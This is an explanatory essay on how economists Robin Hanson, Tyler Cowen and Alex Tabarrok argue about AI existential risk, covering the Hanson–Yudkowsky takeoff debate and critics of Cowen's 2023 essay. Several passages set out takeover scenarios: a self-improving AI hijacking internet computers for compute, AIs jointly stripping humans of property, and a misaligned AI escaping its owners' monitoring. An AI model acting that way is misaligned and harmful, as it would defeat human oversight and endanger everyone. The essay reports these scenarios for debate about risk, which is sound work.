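# Three George Mason University economists on AI risk: Tyler Cowen, Alex Tabarrok and Robin Hanson

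## The three economists, their university and the Mercatus Center

Tyler Cowen, Alex Tabarrok and Robin Hanson teach economics at George Mason University, a public university in northern Virginia. They have written about artificial intelligence for years, mostly outside academic journals. Cowen and Tabarrok have run the blog Marginal Revolution since 2003 and wrote the textbook *Modern Principles of Economics*. Hanson founded the blog Overcoming Bias and wrote *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a hypothetical economy where software copies of human brains do nearly all the work.

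All three usually count as skeptics in the debate over AI risk, but the word can mislead. They doubt that AI will bring catastrophe, or that it will far surpass human ability in a matter of days or months. They agree that it will be powerful but have disagreed about how soon. Hanson's book assumes machines that displace almost all human labor. Cowen's latest book is *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, and according to Athenaeum Review's *Tyler Cowen*, he encourages readers to use an AI assistant alongside the text or in place of it.

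The catastrophe at issue is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people who build AI take it seriously. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that people in the industry "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put his own estimate of the risk above 10 percent, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). Such an estimate is nicknamed P(doom).

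Hubinger works on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Much of the worry concerns what happens around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Authors define AGI differently, so readers learn little from a forecast of it without its author's definition.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each gain helps produce the next. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so an endless series of redesigns fits within two years. But if good ideas also get harder to find,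 at a rate that cancels these gains, each redesign takes as long as the last and AI improves steadily rather than explosively. Speed affects the danger because a slow takeoff gives people time to notice and correct a badly aligned system, and leaves rivals strong enough to check whichever system is ahead.

### Three careers and two blogs

Cowen holds the Holbert L. Harris Chair of Economics at George Mason, where he earned his undergraduate degree before earning a doctorate at Harvard, according to the Mercatus Center's *Tyler Cowen*. He writes a column for The Free Press and previously wrote columns for Bloomberg and The New York Times. Tabarrok earned his doctorate at George Mason. The Mercatus Center's *Alex Tabarrok* lists subjects ranging from patents and drug regulation to bounty hunters and the supply of organs for transplant. Tabarrok also directs the university's Center for the Study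 of Public Choice, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Alex Tabarrok*. Public choice is the branch of economics that studies voters, politicians and officials as people with interests of their own.

Hanson has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*. He finished a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997 and joined George Mason's economics faculty in 1999, where he is an associate professor. He was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the first academic centers to study existential risk, until it closed in 2024.

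Hanson gained his place in the AI debate through Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of human judgment that he started in 2006. Its most prolific contributor was soon Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and co-founder of the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For about two years Yudkowsky posted there almost daily on how to reason well and why advanced AI could be lethal. Many early readers of the case for AI doom therefore found it on Hanson's blog, where Hanson argued against it. The two men debated the speed of takeoff at length in 2008, and MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his old posts to a new site, LessWrong, where he continued writing and which became the main meeting place for people worried about AI. People Hanson disagreed with continued to seek his views, and his later interviewers included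 MIRI in 2013, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2014 and the research group AI Impacts in 2019. All three interviews are on the reading list in the EA Forum's *Robin Hanson*.

The blog also covered disagreement, a subject on which Hanson and Cowen had worked together. "Are Disagreements Honest?", their joint paper listed among the publications in George Mason University's *Robin D Hanson*, builds on a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Under the theorem, two rational people who start from the same prior beliefs must hold the same opinion if each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Real people who learn of a disagreement mostly go on disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson concluded that most of them are not the honest truth-seekers they take themselves to be, since they give their own judgment extra weight simply because it is theirs.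 That criticism could also apply to Cowen and Hanson themselves in the long dispute over AI risk.

Marginal Revolution is more miscellaneous, with several short posts a day on economics, books, travel and whatever else interests Cowen and Tabarrok. AI was one topic among many there until the chatbots arrived. Cowen published his 2023 essay on existential risk on the blog, and he also uses it to announce grants.

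### Habits of thought

The habits described below explain a good deal about how the three approach AI, though economists at other universities share many of them. Cowen and Tabarrok express two of these habits in one line of their textbook: "A price is a signal wrapped up in an incentive."

The incentive half concerns what people gain by acting as they do, and how a different reward would change what they do. Tabarrok advised the US government during the pandemic on incentives to speed up vaccine production, and the Mercatus Center lists a policy brief of his on large innovation prizes. A prize pays only for a result that works, so the sponsor does not need to guess which laboratory will succeed, and the laboratories have a reason to drop failing approaches.

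The signal half is the idea that prices carry information. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce. Hanson has applied this idea to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. He has worked on these markets since 1988 and helped to design the first one inside a company in 1990. His paper "Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?" (2013) proposes a form of government based on them, called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare, W. Speculators would then trade on the value of W in two markets, one conditional on a proposed policy passing and the other on it failing. Trades in the market whose condition is not met would be void. The two prices estimate E[W | policy] and E[W | no policy], and the policy would become law if the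 first is clearly higher.

A third habit is taking the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar past cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. Cowen used it in July 2026 against Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. Acemoglu had written that automation breaks the link between mass production and shared prosperity. Cowen thought automation created that link, and pointed to "the whole history since the Industrial Revolution." He asked for cases since the Second World War in which automation had on the whole lowered real wages in a rich country. Acemoglu replied that the record mixes machines that take over tasks with technologies that create new ones, and that the new tasks accounted for much of the rise in wages. He said that where robots spread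 fast in American industry, the wages of the workers they competed with fell. Cowen countered that the new tasks often come from machines too, which Acemoglu granted.

Their exchange shows that an outside view is weakest at its first step, when a forecaster must decide which past cases are similar and cannot get the answer from the historical record. A forecaster who compares AI to the steam engine and the computer will expect disruption followed by higher incomes, while one who thinks a machine that can do all mental work has no precedent will consider two centuries of rising wages irrelevant.

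The last habit is doubting that a central planner has enough knowledge or incentive to decide well for everybody. The clearest example is Tabarrok's long campaign against the Food and Drug Administration, and one of his recent articles is called "RFK Jr.'s FDA Is Killing New Drug Development." He argues that the agency errs toward delay because the public blames officials who approve a harmful drug but doesn't see the patients who die waiting for a delayed one. Cowen is less of a populist about this than his libertarian reputation suggests. He told Acemoglu that an educated elite should settle actual policies as far as possible, and called that "close to my view."

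### The Mercatus Center

Cowen and Tabarrok also hold posts at the Mercatus Center, a research center on George Mason's campuses whose name is Latin for "market." The Center dates its founding to 1980 and describes its work as training graduate students, doing research and bringing the results to policymakers. Cowen is its chairman and faculty director. Tabarrok, once a Mercatus doctoral fellow, holds the Bartley J. Madden Chair in Economics there alongside his university professorship. Hanson is their colleague at the university, but neither of his university biographies lists a Mercatus post.

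The Mercatus Center is an independent nonprofit and says it takes no money from the university or from any government, but the university's provost appoints its faculty director, who reports to the provost. The Intercept's *The Mercatus Center Is a Part of George Mason University* (2018) describes the terms of the relationship. Under the affiliation agreement, Mercatus staff are not university employees, though they carry university ID cards and can become affiliate faculty. The Center leases its campus offices for one dollar over 28 years. This is a form of support even without a cash payment, and critics emphasize it. *George Mason University's Donor Problem*, from the American Association of University Professors, objects to the cheap space, the tuition waivers for staff and the free use of the university's name.

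Mercatus says it gets 58 percent of its funding from foundations, 40 percent from individuals and 2 percent from businesses, but doesn't say which year these figures cover. Its best-known backer is Charles Koch, the industrialist and libertarian philanthropist. His foundation has given it money, and he sat on its board when the Chronicle of Philanthropy published *Tyler Cowen's Free Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants*. Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, lists the George Mason University Foundation and Vanguard Charitable as the two largest funders. The first receives and manages private gifts for the university's benefit, and the second passes on its account holders' money, so the filings may not identify the original donors.

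The evidence does not show that donors shaped the three men's opinions on AI. In 2018 the university's president, Ángel Cabrera, acknowledged that gift agreements from 2003 to 2011 had given some donors a part in selecting and evaluating professors. That controversy over donors concerned appointments, not AI. Hanson published "If Uploads Come First," which he later developed into *The Age of Em*, in 1994, five years before George Mason hired him. A critic would need evidence such as a change of position after a gift to show that money had shaped anyone's view of AI risk.

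### Grants, a podcast and policy papers

Emergent Ventures, which Cowen founded at Mercatus in 2018, makes quick grants to individuals. The technology investor Peter Thiel was its main backer at the start. Asked what the program funds, Cowen answered, "Individuals with projects to change the world for the better, can be anything." In April 2022 he added a round for AI researchers in emerging economies, according to the EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures*, and AI projects have regularly been among the winners since. In September 2025 a grantee in Frankfurt received a grant to outline the German regulatory code with language models, according to Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 46th cohort* (2025). That December, the projects in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 50th cohort* (2025) included a publication outlet for science written by AI and a tool to diagnose endometriosis.

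Most of these grants go to people who want to use AI or speed up its development, but a few support work closer to AI safety. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 56th cohort* (July 2026) includes an 18-year-old in Gothenburg working on AI evaluations, which are tests of what a model can and will do, and a pair in Brussels with a project called "Preparing Europe for Transformative AI."

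The Center also reaches a wide audience through the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Its producer, Jeff Holmes, said in the Conversations with Tyler (2025) retrospective that the show released 36 episodes in 2025, more than in any earlier year. AI comes up often, usually in practical terms. In January 2026 Cowen interviewed Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor hires experts to train AI models. On October 10, 2026, before a live audience, he asked Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, whether AI will break cryptography (episode listing in Apple Podcasts' *Conversations with Tyler*).

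Mercatus's policy staff work on narrower questions and take a recognizable position. In the Mercatus Center's *What's Next for Mercatus in 2026* (2026), Ben Brophy, a vice president, wrote that the Center favors "post-hoc accountability over prior restraint" and opposes early licensing and rules that target AI models as such. This means the law should punish harm after it happens and not make developers ask permission first. Ball (2025), in *State AI Policy Principles*, similarly advised state legislators to regulate conduct and not models, and compared much of the government's approach to regulating light bulbs. The rule is workable for fraud or faked images, since the victim can sue and the lawsuit deters others. It is poorly suited to extinction, since no court would be left to hear the case, and a person who shares Hubinger's estimate will want some restraint beforehand.

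Much of the Center's AI research, though, concerns jobs. In *Building an AI-Ready America*, Sharfuddin (2026) testified to a House subcommittee in February 2026 on the adoption of AI at work. In July her colleague Liya Palagashvili told a Senate subcommittee that the evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI. In *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) reported that from early 2024 to early 2026, applications to start businesses with no apparent plans to hire rose 26.8 percent in sectors highly exposed to AI and fell 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. Some work may be moving from firms to self-employment, which payroll figures don't count. She called the pattern in applications descriptive, since other shocks to those sectors could have produced it.

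Ball, Sharfuddin and Palagashvili each published with a notice that their ideas are not official positions of Mercatus or the university. Cowen directs the Center but did not write these papers, so the three writers' views on licensing or payroll data don't show what he thinks about extinction. He and Tabarrok have argued about extinction under their own names, mainly on Marginal Revolution, and Hanson has done so on Overcoming Bias, which has no connection to Mercatus.

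## Robin Hanson's case against a sudden AI takeoff

When Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating on Overcoming Bias in November 2008, Hanson wrote that they agreed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI could go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of that below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10 percent (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

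Yudkowsky calls the scenario "foom," a burst of self-improvement over weeks or hours that leaves one AI far ahead of the rest of the world. He noticed that most critics doubted AI would improve that fast, while Hanson doubted that the burst would happen inside one project.

### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing the process that makes improvements from the thing it improves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but a better cat does not make natural selection work better. People produced science, but science did not change how the brain is wired. In recursive self-improvement, the AI would be both the improver and the thing improved.

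Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared this to saving. The income from a bond that pays a constant amount adds up linearly, y = mt. If the owner reinvests the income in more bonds, dy/dt = my and the total grows as e^(mt). Computer hardware was already improving exponentially with human researchers, whose brains run at a constant speed. If the researchers ran on that hardware, the equation would become something like dy/dt = e^y. Its solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at the finite time C.

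He did not take the infinity literally, but he concluded that self-improvement would either peter out or explode, because a smooth path between the two would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A nuclear pile behaves this way. Over ten thousand rounds, the neutron population shrinks to about a four-hundredth if each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones, and grows about 400 times if each leads to 1.0006.

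The pile shows that a threshold can exist, but not how fast an AI would grow beyond it. The rate m in e^(mt) can take any value, and if m is small, the curve takes decades to rise much. Yudkowsky looked to biology and hardware for evidence about speed. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA and have much the same brain anatomy, yet a human brain of roughly four times the volume can do physics, and four chimpanzees together cannot. He thought this was only weak evidence of a threshold, since five million years of evolution leave room for many adaptations. Neurons also fire at most about 100 times a second, while a processor in 2008 ran two billion cycles a second. Even a slowly improving AI might break into poorly defended computers across the internet, and the extra computing power could push it past the critical point.

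### Many small innovations

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps every gain secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real example he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in detail, and he had a skilled team that used its tools to improve them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

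Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because better tools helped the team somewhat but didn't redesign their brains. The reply is fair, and it also means that history contains no test of the strong loop, in which a mind redesigns itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky then argued about what makes a mind capable. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its few most important design features, from its content, meaning the many smaller parts and knowledge inside it. He cited Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko was the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky most admired. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and he then spent years entering common-sense knowledge by hand into a database called Cyc. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc's contents as fake knowledge. He wrote that if its English words were replaced with random symbols, nothing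 it understood would remain except some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that by content he meant more than facts such as the capital of France. He also meant whatever helps a mind direct its attention well, which he said people inherit in vast amounts.

Hanson argued that architecture would have to supply a great many breakthroughs for one project to overtake the rest of the world. He imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and giving just enough help to find the next. Together they would multiply ability by 2²⁰, about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. He also objected to Yudkowsky's equations. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually still ordinary exponential growth. A model that includes only two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns will produce infinite growth regardless of what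 would actually happen.

Whether AI projects can copy one another's advances matters as much as the size of each advance. Yudkowsky argued that AIs of different designs could hardly share what they had learned, because each would store its concept of an apple, for example, in its own format. AI projects at the time rarely used one another's content. Hanson thought this was because academics gain more from a novel paper than from making their work compatible. New technologies tend to start out in many incompatible designs and converge once people sell them. After that, a project that works alone from scratch rarely beats groups that share improvements.

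In February 2010, Hanson illustrated his case by comparing minds to cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people and businesses there are arranged, and nobody fully understands the arrangement. So a genius with a deep theory of cities might design a far better one, use the profits to improve the theory, and take over the world. Nobody fears this, because cities work well through countless details that improve gradually, and Hanson thinks minds do too.

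The disagreement is about lumpiness, meaning how far progress comes in a few large steps held by one developer rather than many small steps spread among many developers. Neither man's best example fully matches the case they disagreed about. Engelbart and New York support the argument for small steps, but neither involves a mind that can edit itself. The chimpanzee comparison does involve a change in minds, but that change took millions of years, and our ancestors built up language and culture along the way.

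### The live debate of 2011

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky met in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson began by conceding that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on the problem, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. But he objected to treating Yudkowsky's scenario as the most likely future. He compared the AI that grows to mastery in a basement to Captain Nemo, who invents a whole submarine civilization on an island with a few helpers.

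In the live debate, Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, with some thirty thousand genes for the entire body. Based on what cognitive science already understood, he guessed that general intelligence required about ten more major insights. He later said that one or two might be enough for a takeover, since whatever set humans apart had been enough for them to outcompete every other species.

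Hanson agreed that humans had come to dominate other species but disputed the cause. He said humans had probably had language for a million years and had since become vastly more powerful by accumulating culture. If some humans with better brains lived alone in a forest, he argued, the rest of us would still outcompete them. This also answers the genome argument well. A small genome shows that the instructions for building a newborn's brain are short, but the newborn then spends twenty years absorbing what other people know. However, modern AI systems can absorb much of that knowledge from text, so needing it does not by itself keep a machine far behind.

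Yudkowsky called it embarrassing that they still disagreed, since both knew Aumann's theorem.

### The growth calculation

Hanson expects a turbulent future. In "Economics of the Singularity" (2008) and related work, he describes history as a series of growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. It therefore grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 67 times as fast under industry as under farming.

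If the next jump in the growth rate were as large as the last, a factor of 67, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to a little under three months. A 250-fold jump would cut it to about three weeks. If the economy doubled every three months, output would grow sixteenfold in a year, compared with growth of about 5 percent a year in the industrial era. In December 2008 Hanson advised readers to watch for such a transition, lasting several years, sometime in the next century.

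The calculation gives only the world's total output, so to judge who would gain, Hanson looked at how far ahead the pioneers of each growth mode had pulled. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through neighbors copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh led early in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer but still depended on trade. Hanson thinks the lead narrowed mainly because information came to leak more easily, and he expects AI to follow the pattern. The AI industry as a whole might grow very fast without one project leaving the others behind.

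Hanson estimated that an AI would need about sixty doublings of its capacity to go from insignificance to mastery of the world. At three months per doubling, that would take fifteen years. For a sudden takeoff, or "foom", to happen in a week, each doubling would have to take less than three hours. Yudkowsky rejected this picture and imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI mastered nanotechnology, and more growth after that. Two to six orders of magnitude are 7 to 20 doublings, which would take about two to five years at Hanson's rate. Yudkowsky also wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument, so the two are closer on speed than their language suggests. Hanson noted that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it, but Yudkowsky thought a project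 might well stay secret for two years.

A forecast based on two past jumps is fragile. The jumps differ in size almost fourfold, and the foraging figure depends on guesses about prehistoric populations. The forecast also depends heavily on which past events are used for comparison. Yudkowsky would have compared self-improving AI to the origin of life and of human intelligence, either of which makes a local takeover look more natural. He also complained that Hanson's method gave the same doubling time whether the next great invention was a superintelligence or a set of pills that each added five IQ points. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, an average over all the inventions that might come next. That is consistent, but it makes the estimate less useful for forecasting the effects of AI in particular. Hanson himself gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series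 would not continue roughly as before.

### Law, property and insurance

Many competing AIs could still be a disaster for people. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun one another than that they won't jointly outrun humans. The AIs might then agree to write slow and defenseless humans out of the legal system. Hanson thinks AIs would need property rights and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, and that seizing human property would put those institutions at risk. He expected even unproductive humans to keep a tiny fraction of future income, which would be plenty because the total would be so large. He returned to the theme in "Prefer Law to Values" (2009), which Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists as one of the main pieces.

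This is the least secure part of his case. States have often robbed a minority while their courts still enforced contracts for everyone else. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, raised the example of Jews in Poland in 1940 when he debated Hanson in 2024. If AIs can tell human property from their own and have nothing to fear from humans, they could respect the law among themselves without extending its protection to us.

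Hanson's policy proposals use the same institutions. He would require AI developers, like owners of pit bulls, to show that they can pay for the harm their AI might do, perhaps by buying insurance. Insurers afraid of large claims would test for dangers and slow development where necessary. This could work well for damage of ordinary size, but neither insurance nor the lawsuits that Mercatus relies on would work against extinction. An insurer loses no more from extinction than from any other catastrophe that bankrupts it.

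Hanson has also proposed insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs. Workers could buy it cheaply while that prospect looks remote. The insurer would have to back the policies with assets that gain value from automation, or it would fail when everybody claimed.

### Why Hanson would wait

In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He had reached a similar figure in 2012 from researchers' estimates of their own progress. He also thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk.

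Both opinions depend on how lumpy progress in AI is. If AI arrives in one unpredictable leap, on average 200 years from now, the chance of it arriving is half a percent in every year, including the next, and it makes sense to prepare now. If it instead takes thousands of small steps, the date will fall fairly close to the average, perhaps 10 percent sooner or later, and the chance of it arriving next year is negligible. As evidence for small steps, Hanson cited academic citation counts, in which the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total in every field. He also cited the record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the overall gain. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but said it was no bigger than earlier lumps in computing.

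Citations are an indirect measure, since they count how often researchers use a paper, not how much it adds to what machines can do. Even smooth progress gives little warning to people who don't know how much further it has to go. To judge that distance, Hanson relied on experienced AI researchers, who in his view agreed in 2019 that they were not close.

To explain why early work would be wasted, Hanson asked the interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that they would know too little to help, and that resources saved for later would achieve more. He also feared that after decades of premature warnings, the public would ignore a real one. He said he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence of important differences in architecture between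 human and other primate brains. He wanted somebody to track the automation of American jobs as a measure of progress.

He made the case for delay again in "Why Not Wait on AI Risk?" (2022). Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, noted that Hanson had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and that machine learning had advanced much faster than uploading. Alexander thought this made Hanson's position less relevant, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had taken over the case for gradual takeoff. The criticism applies to Hanson's forecast of which technology would come first, but not to his argument about small steps and copying, which does not depend on uploads.

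In 2023, after ChatGPT made AI risk a public subject, Hanson returned to it with essays on how much the doom scenario requires. One system must improve itself by orders of magnitude while its rivals do not. It must become far better at nearly everything important and manage its own enormous internal coordination. It must be an agent with its own plans, not a tool, its goals must conflict with ours, and its owners must fail to notice and stop it. He judged that the next transition would last roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal the problem. He added that the new chatbots looked especially unlike the feared system.

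Shapira reports that Hanson's P(doom) in their 2024 debate was under 1 percent, and that Hanson reached it by multiplying the probabilities of such conditions. With seven independent conditions at 50 percent each, the product is 1 in 128, or about 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that the conditions are not independent, and he is right that this affects the result. An AI that has already improved a thousandfold and has goals that differ from its owners' is also more likely to escape their monitoring. If two conditions each have a 50 percent chance, and the other five each rise to 80 percent once those two hold, the product is about 8 percent.

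Chatbots had not changed Hanson's timeline by then. He still thought AGI, meaning machines that can take over human work generally, might be a century away, because he judged progress by the share of jobs that machines had taken. He expected that share to rise visibly before any danger became acute. Shapira compared this to tigers waiting for the Industrial Revolution before they worried about humans. Job figures would warn us in time only if new AI abilities showed up in employment data before they gave AI power. Hanson's view of innovation makes that plausible, since he thinks new abilities must spread through the economy to matter much. Job figures would not reassure a critic who expects one system to gain most of its abilities internally.

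### Fear of our descendants

Hanson also thinks so many people find the doom scenario convincing because much of the fear of AI is fear of descendants who will differ from us. The idea goes back to at least December 2008, when he wrote that beliefs and values would keep changing as each generation added to its heritage. He gave the example of uploaded people who are only mildly upset at death when other recent copies of them survive, and said this didn't seem terrible to him. Yudkowsky asked what would be good about such a future if almost nobody in it valued what we value. If the answer was nothing, he wrote, people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

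Hanson was making the point in public by August 2023, the date of an item titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers" in George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*. He counts AIs as our descendants too, because they will come out of our culture and learn from our writing. Our ancestors would have disliked much of modern life, and few of us think they were entitled to prevent it. Hanson sees the wish to control AIs' values forever as a form of prejudice against outsiders.

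The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Hanson in "Does AI Risk 'Other' the AIs?" (2024). He took the charge seriously and agreed that a desire to control the whole future deserves suspicion. But he argued that the people Hanson criticizes, including Yudkowsky, do not care whether a mind runs on silicon, and that many would gladly give moral weight to conscious AIs. They fear that AIs will kill everyone, and objecting to being murdered is not prejudice against the murderer's kind. Similarly, parents can accept that their children will hold strange opinions without accepting that the children may kill them.

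That answers Hanson on violence, but he has a harder question for anyone who would also regret a peaceful future run by minds with alien values. Human values have changed a great deal in a few centuries and would probably keep changing without AI, so they have to explain why such change would be a catastrophe only if it came through AI.

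## Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok on AI risk

Hanson disputed the case for doom one step at a time, but Cowen declined to argue that way. He explained why in "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history," posted on Marginal Revolution on March 27, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The essay of March 2023

Cowen (2023) began by claiming that almost all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history." Their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and they saw no truly radical technological change. He thought AI would bring such change, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance and relative safety.

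Cowen thinks everyone fails to predict the medium- and long-term effects of a major new technology, although people can forecast the short-term effects imperfectly. Nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era knew what it would bring. Even so, he wrote, anyone replaying history would accept the printing press at once.

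Cowen concluded in favor of "radical agnosticism," the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He argued that clever people come to expect doom because destruction is easier to describe than the countless adjustments by which a society copes, so the longer they reason about an unknown future, the gloomier they get. He still favored work on alignment, as he would favor improving any technology, and had funded some through Emergent Ventures.

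Cowen wrote that "we should take the plunge" on AI because the calm period is ending with or without it. To the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, he replied that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He argued that a country that goes ahead gets cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership, while one that holds back will go through the upheaval anyway and may get nothing for it. If Americans waited, they would face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no hope of an international agreement when governments could not revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

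The economics writer Noah Smith (2023) praised the essay but rejected its opening premise, arguing that the world had been changing radically for over a decade. If he is right, Cowen's answer about the plane is somewhat weaker, because people who have already adapted to the internet and the smartphone are not leaving a calm period, and turning down one more technology would not by itself throw them into chaos.

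### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to conclude that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, and argued that nobody would be reassured by not knowing what was about to happen.

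Alexander tried to repair Cowen's argument in three ways, but none worked. Cowen might have meant that inventions rarely kill everyone, since none of the hundred or so major ones since agriculture has. But a smarter species has also replaced its human-like ancestor about a dozen times, and the ancestor died out every time. An agnostic forecaster has no reason to choose one record over the other. Or Cowen might have reasoned that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so deserves a probability of 1 percent. Anybody could then lower the estimated risk by inventing more futures, such as aliens who want to buy uranium or aliens who have come as missionaries. Finally, Alexander considered giving the danger no weight until somebody proves it. He recalled that doctors in early 2020 saw no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, because nobody had yet done the study.

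Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33 percent and asked what number Cowen meant by calling it a "distant possibility." But Alexander went too far himself when he added that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50 percent, since ignorance doesn't justify a high number any more than a low one. Under his 50 percent rule, "AI kills everyone," "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" would each get 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent.

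Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered Cowen almost line by line. He argued that doom doesn't depend on any specific scenario. In his view, people will build systems that are smarter and faster than humans, that can copy themselves, and that someone has given a goal. Control of the future will then pass to those systems in one way or another. He reasoned that Earth suits humans because human intelligence has been shaping it, and that humans could not survive most of the ways another intelligence might arrange it. He therefore considered the good outcomes to be the specific and unlikely ones, and thought a true agnostic should be frightened. He added that he would side with Cowen on almost any other technology, and on GPT-4 itself.

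This reverses Cowen's argument, but counting possible worlds is no more reliable than counting possible futures. Engineers train AI systems to be useful to people and discard many that are not, so the results are not a random sample of all possible minds. Mowshowitz's better point is that much more capable agents usually get their way. Whether that holds for AI depends on how people build and control it, and Cowen wanted to avoid arguing at that level of detail.

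### Going ahead as a policy

Cowen's argument works better as policy advice. A government deciding whether to slow down does not need to know the total risk, only whether slowing down would reduce it. Mowshowitz, without endorsing the numbers, described a case in which there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China builds it. If those were the only choices, America should go ahead despite the high risk.

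But America could also build AGI more slowly. Suppose extra safety work would cut the risk from an American AGI to 40 percent, while the delay gave China a chance q of getting there first. The total risk in percent would be 40(1 − q) + 75q, which is less than 50 as long as q is below about 29 percent. So the right policy depends on how likely China is to catch up and how much safety the extra time buys, and radical agnosticism provides no estimate of either. Cowen did make a short-term forecast about China and diplomacy, which his own rule permits. Mowshowitz doubted the forecast, pointing out in April 2023 that Beijing had drafted strict rules for the training data and output of chatbots, which would be odd if the Chinese government were unwilling to accept any limits on AI.

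As a claim about policy, the essay is a sound argument against one country permanently halting AI development while its rivals continue. It is a much weaker argument against a delay of a few months or compulsory testing. It also gives no reason to feel calm, since going ahead can be the best choice available and still be very dangerous.

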